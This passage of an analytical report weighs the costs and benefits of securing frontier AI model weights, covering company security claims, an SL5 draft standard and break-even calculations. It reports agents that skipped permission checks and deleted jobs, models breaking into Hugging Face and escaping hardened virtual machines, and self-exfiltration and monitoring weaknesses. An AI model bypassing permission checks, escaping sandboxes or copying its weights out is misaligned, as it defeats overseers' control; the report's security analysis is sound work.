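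Tests like this can also stop working as models improve, as Anthropic's earlier ones did. A simpler trigger would be easier to check. For example, a company could require SL3 for every model that its researchers use heavily, and start work on SL4 once AI agents write most of its code. Such a rule would sometimes require security earlier than needed, so its value depends on how much the security costs. The company could also start with the SL4 measures that are quicker to put in place, such as tight caps on outgoing data.

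### What the companies claim about their security

Anthropic has published the most about its own position. In August it reported that its weight security was at ASL-3 and that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new attack methods. In November it announced that it had met a threshold for which it recommends security close to SL4. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still lists the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026), so the company recommends SL4 to the industry without requiring it of itself.

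The August report lists ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, lists of permitted programs, physical security keys and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. Some resemble measures in RAND's higher security levels. But Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls and removed those caveats from the public version without showing which six they concern. The redactions may deny attackers useful information, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how complete the controls are.

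Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as it checks customers more carefully and makes distillation harder. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a crackdown on distillation raises the value of a stolen copy. Anthropic also expects to have more places to defend, because it is adding computing power from providers whose security varies.

Research uplift does not seem to have been the reason for Anthropic's existing protections. In February the company listed only two safeguards against the risk from automated research: monitoring models' research abilities and checking the models for dangerous goals. It listed controls against weight theft under chemical and biological weapons. It plans ambitious "moonshot" security projects for models that reach the research threshold, and the August report indicated that it meant to complete them by the time models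 reached it. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had made only marginal progress on its plans for that threshold. He thought the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and objected that the company was still relying on ASL-3.

| Company | Recent finding | Public claim about weight security | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold for doubled progress met, based on expected models (November 2026) | ASL-3, which leaves out sophisticated insiders and targeted state attacks | METR reviewed the research findings and tested some internal monitoring |
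| Google | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, in its report on Gemini 4 Argon | Protection may often exceed the recommended levels; the framework gives no level achieved | Penetration tests and other assessments, with no results in the framework |
| OpenAI | Astra rated Critical for cybersecurity, a separate category from self-improvement | Listed controls, with no RAND level | Its framework requires audits; Hacktron reached its internal code in July |

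None of these checks shows that a company could protect its weights from an attack by a state. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August report on automated research, but the details of weight security are in a separate appendix. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. That system is one defence against a model that tries to copy itself out, but a human thief would face other controls. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the whole report but had not done so by August.

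An incident in the August report shows why a list of controls is not enough. An Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources, and the company did not monitor that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the damage, and had no monitoring record to confirm that the deletion was a mistake. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on such systems.

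Once models reach the research threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for at least one independent expert to review its risk reports, including the progress of its security projects. The company expects to publish these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

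## What strong security costs and when it is worth it

A developer that wants SL4 or SL5 in time has to start building it before it is sure of needing it, so the drawbacks matter. The main one is slower research, because researchers use the weights every day and security makes them harder to reach. The expense matters less. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars, but American companies plan to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

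The lower security levels seem affordable. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it had implemented ASL-3 by itself "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", though it gave no figure and warned that this might not hold for higher levels. Google gives no figure for the cost of SL4 either. The draft SL5 standard shows most clearly how daily work would change, and the burden of SL4 should fall between those of ASL-3 and SL5.

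### Slower experiments, vetted staff and special chips

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues keeps the weights in "enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Training, fine-tuning and running the model happen there, and the machines accept only code that has passed testing and carries a digital signature. A researcher who now edits a training script and reruns it within minutes would have to wait for approval. The wait would be a greater disadvantage for AI agents, since much of their advantage comes from trying many changes quickly. The draft reduces this problem by letting AI models run their own research experiments elsewhere on the secure network. New data from outside would also have to pass automated screening and human review.

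Each enclave must sit in a single facility with a physical cap on outgoing data, and anything too big for the cap must be moved on encrypted disks. A company that spreads one training run over several sites might have to stop. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which disks carry updates between sites once a day. If that fails, the company's largest runs would be limited to the chips at one site, which could be a worse loss than slower coding.

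Staff with the most access would face interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only they could enter the secure rooms without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. Some good researchers would presumably refuse these conditions or fail the vetting.

Chipmakers need years to develop chips with the necessary protections. In the meantime, a company could allow only kernels that it has checked for leaks. But researchers could then no longer freely write new kernels, which is one of the ways they make experiments cheaper.

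Some security goals also conflict with keeping a training run going. A long run saves checkpoints so that it can restart after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the unfinished model. It adds that stopping machines to contain an intrusion wastes expensive computing time, so operators have a reason to hesitate.

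### What OpenAI's hardening cost

The best evidence that strong security delays research comes from measures taken mainly for a purpose other than protecting weights. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each workload before letting it resume. In August, it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads involving Astra were still paused.

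OpenAI's new safeguards were meant to contain models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI told reporters that they were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). The safeguards also help against theft, but OpenAI did not describe the staff vetting or tamper-resistant chips needed to stop a state, so its delays are only a rough guide to the burden of SL4.

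OpenAI says ongoing monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. If that activity takes 40% of a laboratory's chips, monitoring takes another 8%. If the amount of labour stays the same, and labour and experiments are equally important, algorithmic progress would slow by about 4% (0.92^0.5 ≈ 0.96). Experts told Forlini that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is minor for a company of its size.

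On 23 October, more than nine weeks after the August account, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had barred internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how its own models tested the new barriers and found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. Some of the delay evidently came from fixing an environment already in use. IAPS argues that security is simpler and cheaper to build into a data centre from the start, and sometimes can't be added later.

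### Outside safety research and open release

Some safety research requires access to the model's weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, study a model's internal calculations to learn how it reaches its answers. Under the SL5 draft, they would have to work inside the enclaves. A company's own staff could do this with some delay, but a university group would need vetting and a place in the building, or would have to study weaker open models. OpenAI reduced the disruption to its own safety work by moving safety and alignment workloads to the secured systems first.

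Secrecy can also limit scrutiny within a company. Anthropic used to promise all staff with regular clearance access to unredacted risk reports. In July 2026 it changed this to at least 200 employees, because some information that matters to the risk assessment is too sensitive to share widely. Other cleared staff still get a version with few redactions. The change is reasonable for a growing company, but fewer people can now notice a mistake in the most sensitive parts.

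A developer that guards its weights also gives up the benefits of publishing them. If an equally good open model exists, outsiders lose little, but guarding the weights achieves little too.

### A break-even test

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on how much lead they protect. A rough test puts both sides in baseline months. Security pays when:

(p0 − p1)·L > s·M·T

On the left, p0 is the chance of a theft without the extra security, p1 is the chance with it, and L is the lead lost in a theft, as in the earlier formula. On the right, s is the share of its research speed the leader gives up, M is its speed in baseline months per month, and T is the number of months.

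Suppose security cuts the chance of theft over a year from 40% to 10% (p0 = 0.4, p1 = 0.1, T = 12), the leader would lose 12 baseline months to a theft (L = 12), and the leader works at 1.5 times the baseline speed (M = 1.5). Security then saves 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 baseline months on average. Without any slowdown from security, the leader would make 1.5 × 12 = 18 baseline months of progress, so the break-even slowdown is 3.6/18 = 20%. If the thief already has similar AI help, L falls to 9.6 and the break-even slowdown falls to 16%.

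L combines the catch-up gain and the speed-up gain, so we can split the break-even slowdown the same way. The table uses the same probabilities and the values of L from the earlier cases.

| Case | L | M | Lead saved | Break-even slowdown | Part due to catching up | Part due to research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest uplift | 12 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Modest uplift, but the thief already has similar help | 9.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 15% | 1% |
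| Current estimate of uplift, but the thief already has good help | 12.6 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 19% | 13% | 5% |
| Tripled research speed | 33 | 3 | 9.9 | 28% | 8% | 20% |

At modest uplift, a model's help with research justifies a slowdown of only 1% to 5%. The other 15% would be justified even for a model of the same quality that was useless for research. When the model triples research speed, uplift becomes the main reason to accept a slowdown. But each percentage point of slowdown then loses the leader twice as much progress as it does at modest uplift, so the break-even slowdown rises much less than L does.

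Anthropic's reasoning in 2025 fits the result for modest uplift. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers, it explained that the dangers at its lower AI research threshold mostly did not depend on theft of the weights. It was more worried that AI systems would sabotage work inside the company.

A slowdown of 16% or 20% is large. On the usual assumptions, a leader at 1.5 times the baseline speed has about four times the research labour it would have without AI. Its speed drops by 20%, to 1.2 times the baseline, only when that multiple falls to about two. Security could therefore halve the work done by the leader's staff and AI systems before reaching the break-even point. Measures that also reduced computing power, such as ending training across several sites, would reach that point with a smaller loss of labour.

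OpenAI's delays can be measured the same way. In a complete two-week halt, OpenAI would lose just under 4% of a year's research. In a complete halt from 18 August to 23 October, it would lose 18%, which is close to the break-even point, but other research and product work continued throughout. If SL4 slowed research about as much as OpenAI's hardening did, it would probably be worth it.

The theft probabilities are the weakest part of this calculation, since nobody knows the real ones. If a company at SL3 improved its defences but still could not stop states, the chance of theft might fall only from 40% to 30%, and the break-even slowdown would be under 7%. Security that slows the company a lot and still fails against the likely thief is the worst choice, so SL3 is worth having mainly because it causes little slowdown.

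### What the test leaves out

The test treats lead as a single quantity, but a theft helps the thief, while a slowdown helps every competitor. July's two best models appeared less than three weeks apart. A company with a three-week lead that slowed down by 20% would lose that lead in about three and a half months, even if no foreign state stole anything. It could lose customers and staff to a domestic rival while protecting its country's lead over China.

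Misuse adds to the case for security, because L excludes the harm a thief could cause through cyberattacks or weapons without doing any AI research. L also excludes the benefit of making it harder for a model to copy its own weights out.

Slowing AI research through strong security could help or harm safety. If AI is advancing faster than people can learn to control it, a slowdown may be good in itself. But it could also slow safety research, especially by outsiders, and a company that falls behind has less chance to test its safety methods on the strongest models.

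Some people place no value on a lead in itself, or think that protecting one concentrates power dangerously. For them, neither side of the test matters, only the effects on misuse, safety and openness. OpenAI takes a position in between in its cybersecurity action plan. It expects advanced hacking ability to spread around the world whatever the leading laboratories do, and asks whether democracies can turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage for defenders. On that view, a month of lead is worth only as much as the defences people build during it.

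The value of openness is especially hard to estimate. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, a July 2026 paper, models the choice between releasing and withholding weights. It concludes that several quantities needed to make that choice remain unmeasured, including how long different defenders would take to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model and what it would cost them. Anyone who claims that withholding gains time, or that release spreads ability fairly, should first say who is affected, what else those people could use, how much ability the model would add, and which protections could be ready by what date.

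Research uplift is a better reason to withhold the weights of the strongest research models than those of older ones. Rival laboratories with many chips would gain most from the release of the strongest models, and few defenders need a model that can do frontier AI research.

### One developer's security among many

Even security that passes the test may achieve little if a thief can take an equally good model from another developer. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers promise to protect their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

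Suppose two companies have equally good models and a state has a 40% chance of stealing each one. If the two attempts are independent, the state gets at least one model 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If one company cuts its risk to 10%, that chance falls to 46%, and if both do, it falls to 19%. The first company to improve its security therefore reduces the chance by 18 percentage points, and the second reduces it by another 27.

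With the same L, M and T as before, the first company to act could justify a slowdown of 12%. In practice, a state that fails at one company will try harder at the other. If its chance of success there rises to 50%, it gets a model 55% of the time, and the first company can justify a slowdown of only 6%. If both companies act together, each can justify 30%. If strong security slowed each company by 15%, neither would have reason to go first, but both would gain from an agreement to act together, which makes this a collective-action problem.

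Google claims that its recommendations will do little good unless the whole field adopts them. These numbers don't support a claim that strong, because one company's security still has some value if attempts to steal from the others might fail.

### Google's two exceptions

Google allows exceptions to its recommended security for models that other developers protect no better and for open releases whose benefits outweigh the risks. Both exceptions are based on marginal risk. The first makes sense if anyone can already download an equally good research model, because slowing research to prevent a theft would then be wasteful. The reasoning is weaker when the comparable model is closed and merely less secure, because nobody has stolen that model yet and, as the example shows, securing a second company can lower the total risk more than securing the first did. If every developer considered its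 security adequate because it matched the others', the least careful developer would set the standard for all.

Google could narrow the first exception by applying it only when a comparable model is already freely available. It would still avoid pointless security, but a competitor's weak security would no longer be a reason for Google to weaken its own. Google currently decides alone which models are comparable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

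The exception for open release is sensible in principle, because a rule that always required secrecy would ignore what people gain from open models. But Google gives no method for weighing those benefits. A model that has substantially sped up Google's own research would be unusually valuable to every well-equipped laboratory, including careless ones. Such a model seems unlikely to qualify for the exception while it is new, though it might a year later, once open models had caught up.

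### Why Anthropic no longer requires strong security of itself

Anthropic's main reason for moving strong security into its recommendations to the industry was also a collective-action problem. It argued that if it paused until its protections were ready and others didn't, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might be less safe. In its February announcement, it added that the strongest protections in its earlier policy might be impossible without collective action, and that governments had been slow to act.

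The old rule may also have discouraged honesty. A company that must adopt very costly protections, or even pause, once it crosses a threshold has a reason not to admit crossing it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists this among Anthropic's justifications for the change. The thresholds were vague enough to allow this, since Anthropic found that a model could clearly come close to one without anyone being sure it had passed it. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards anyway in such cases. It could have kept the rule and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

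Anthropic's view is that members of a credible safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. This makes sense because a member that obtained another's model would have to guard and use it under the same rules, so much less harm would follow. But a careless member could still lose the model to an outsider. Members would therefore need to inspect one another's security, and a Chinese or American company would have to convince the others that its own government was also bound by the rules.

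Anthropic did keep some firm commitments that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those past its research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their overall protection and delay until it does.

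Both conditions are hard to meet. The first requires a clear lead, which no company seemed to have in July. The second requires evidence about every relevant competitor, and companies keep much of their security secret for good reasons. A third promise helps more with the problem of who goes first. If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay anything.

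Anthropic also makes appeals to marginal risk more visible than Google does. If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and goes ahead partly because others would create that risk anyway, it must explain the comparison and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make it harder to use the argument casually, but they don't make any weights more secure.

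### Whether this excuses inaction

Critics saw the change as a way for Anthropic to escape a promise just as it was about to matter. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published soon after the change, argues that Anthropic cited competition to justify abandoning many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who called the policy "empty". One LessWrong commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to.

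Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, replied in a personal post that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its written rules, but a weaker answer to the charge of excusing inaction. Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace. Its old policy would have required it to protect its weights against states after a similar speed-up, but that requirement no longer applied. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if all of them find it convincing, none will build the protection.

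The collective-action argument is strongest against a long pause by one company, which could do far more harm than good. It doesn't justify skipping measures that take little research time, or delaying work on slow ones. Anthropic accepts this in principle, since its plan includes ambitious security research whatever others do. How quickly that research produces working protections will show whether Anthropic meant the change as realism or as an excuse.

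Nevo gives another reason not to rely on companies alone. A company suffers only a fraction of the harm when a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and it loses ground to competitors if it alone invests heavily in security. Governments can address both problems by paying for part of the protection or by requiring it of every company.

### Cheaper and narrower measures

A company that doesn't implement all of SL4 can still take some measures that reduce the chance of theft at little cost and others that reduce what a thief gains. The table applies a few of these measures to the earlier example, in which the chance of theft is 40%. The figures are based on three assumptions: a cap on outgoing data, used alone, cuts that chance to 30%; secrecy about methods halves the thief's catch-up gain; and export controls halve the thief's supply of chips.

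| Measure | Lead saved at modest uplift | Lead saved at tripled speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full security (chance of theft falls to 10%) | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| Cap on outgoing data alone | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| Guarding research methods | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Chip export controls | 0.4 | 2.8 |

A cap on outgoing data is probably the best value of any security measure. Thiergart and colleagues value it because it still works if an attacker defeats every other defence. Text is compact, so the cap need hardly affect ordinary use. At four bytes per token, a link of one megabyte per second can carry about 22 billion tokens a day, but sending a two-terabyte model over it would take 23 days. However, companies also move weights legitimately, between data centres and to cloud partners, and each such route needs its own protection. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

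If a company guards its research methods, someone who steals the weights could run the model but may struggle to improve it. AI 2027's *Security Forecast* rates the protection of weights and algorithmic secrets on separate scales, which is sensible because a company can do well at one and badly at the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, where staff know only what their own work requires, as the core principle for protecting secrets. That could slow research more than a data cap does, since researchers would learn less from each other's failures. Compartmentalisation may suit a few especially valuable techniques better than a whole laboratory.

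Chip export controls limit how much research a thief can do with a stolen model. On the equal-weights assumption, halving the thief's chips cuts its speed-up gain by about 29% (1 − 0.5^0.5). The thief can still use the stolen model, so it keeps most of the catch-up gain. The controls therefore do little when uplift is modest, but much more once a model triples research speed.

Unlike security, export controls on chips slow a rival whether it steals a model, distils one or builds its own. They mainly burden chip makers and foreign customers rather than the laboratory's researchers. But they don't help against a thief who already has enough chips, and they give the target country a reason to make its own chips. A developer also can't impose export controls, so they can't replace its own security.

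Governments could also try to make theft less attractive. When Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security, the experts put a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI first for importance. Cheaper measures such as shared guidance and response plans ranked higher for cost-effectiveness than confidential computing and a tamper-proof module for weights, neither of which was in the top six. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from the paper's recommendations.

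Deterrence requires knowing who stole a model, and a careful state might never be identified. Deterrence is probably most useful against a theft that would become obvious later, for example because the state's laboratories suddenly improved.

Nevo proposes preparing for SL5 now without deploying all of it yet. The government would develop the hardware, tools and facilities, and companies would deploy the costly parts only if a model became important enough. Small pilot centres could run trained models but not train large ones, and could house a model in an emergency if it turned out to be dangerous after training. Since little of this interferes with daily research, s stays close to zero until someone activates the protections.

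SL5 has to be available as an option before anyone needs it, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the present path, it will probably come too late for automated AI research. Even with everything prepared, the Task Force allows six months for a laboratory to switch, and at the current pace the length of task that models can complete would roughly triple in that time.
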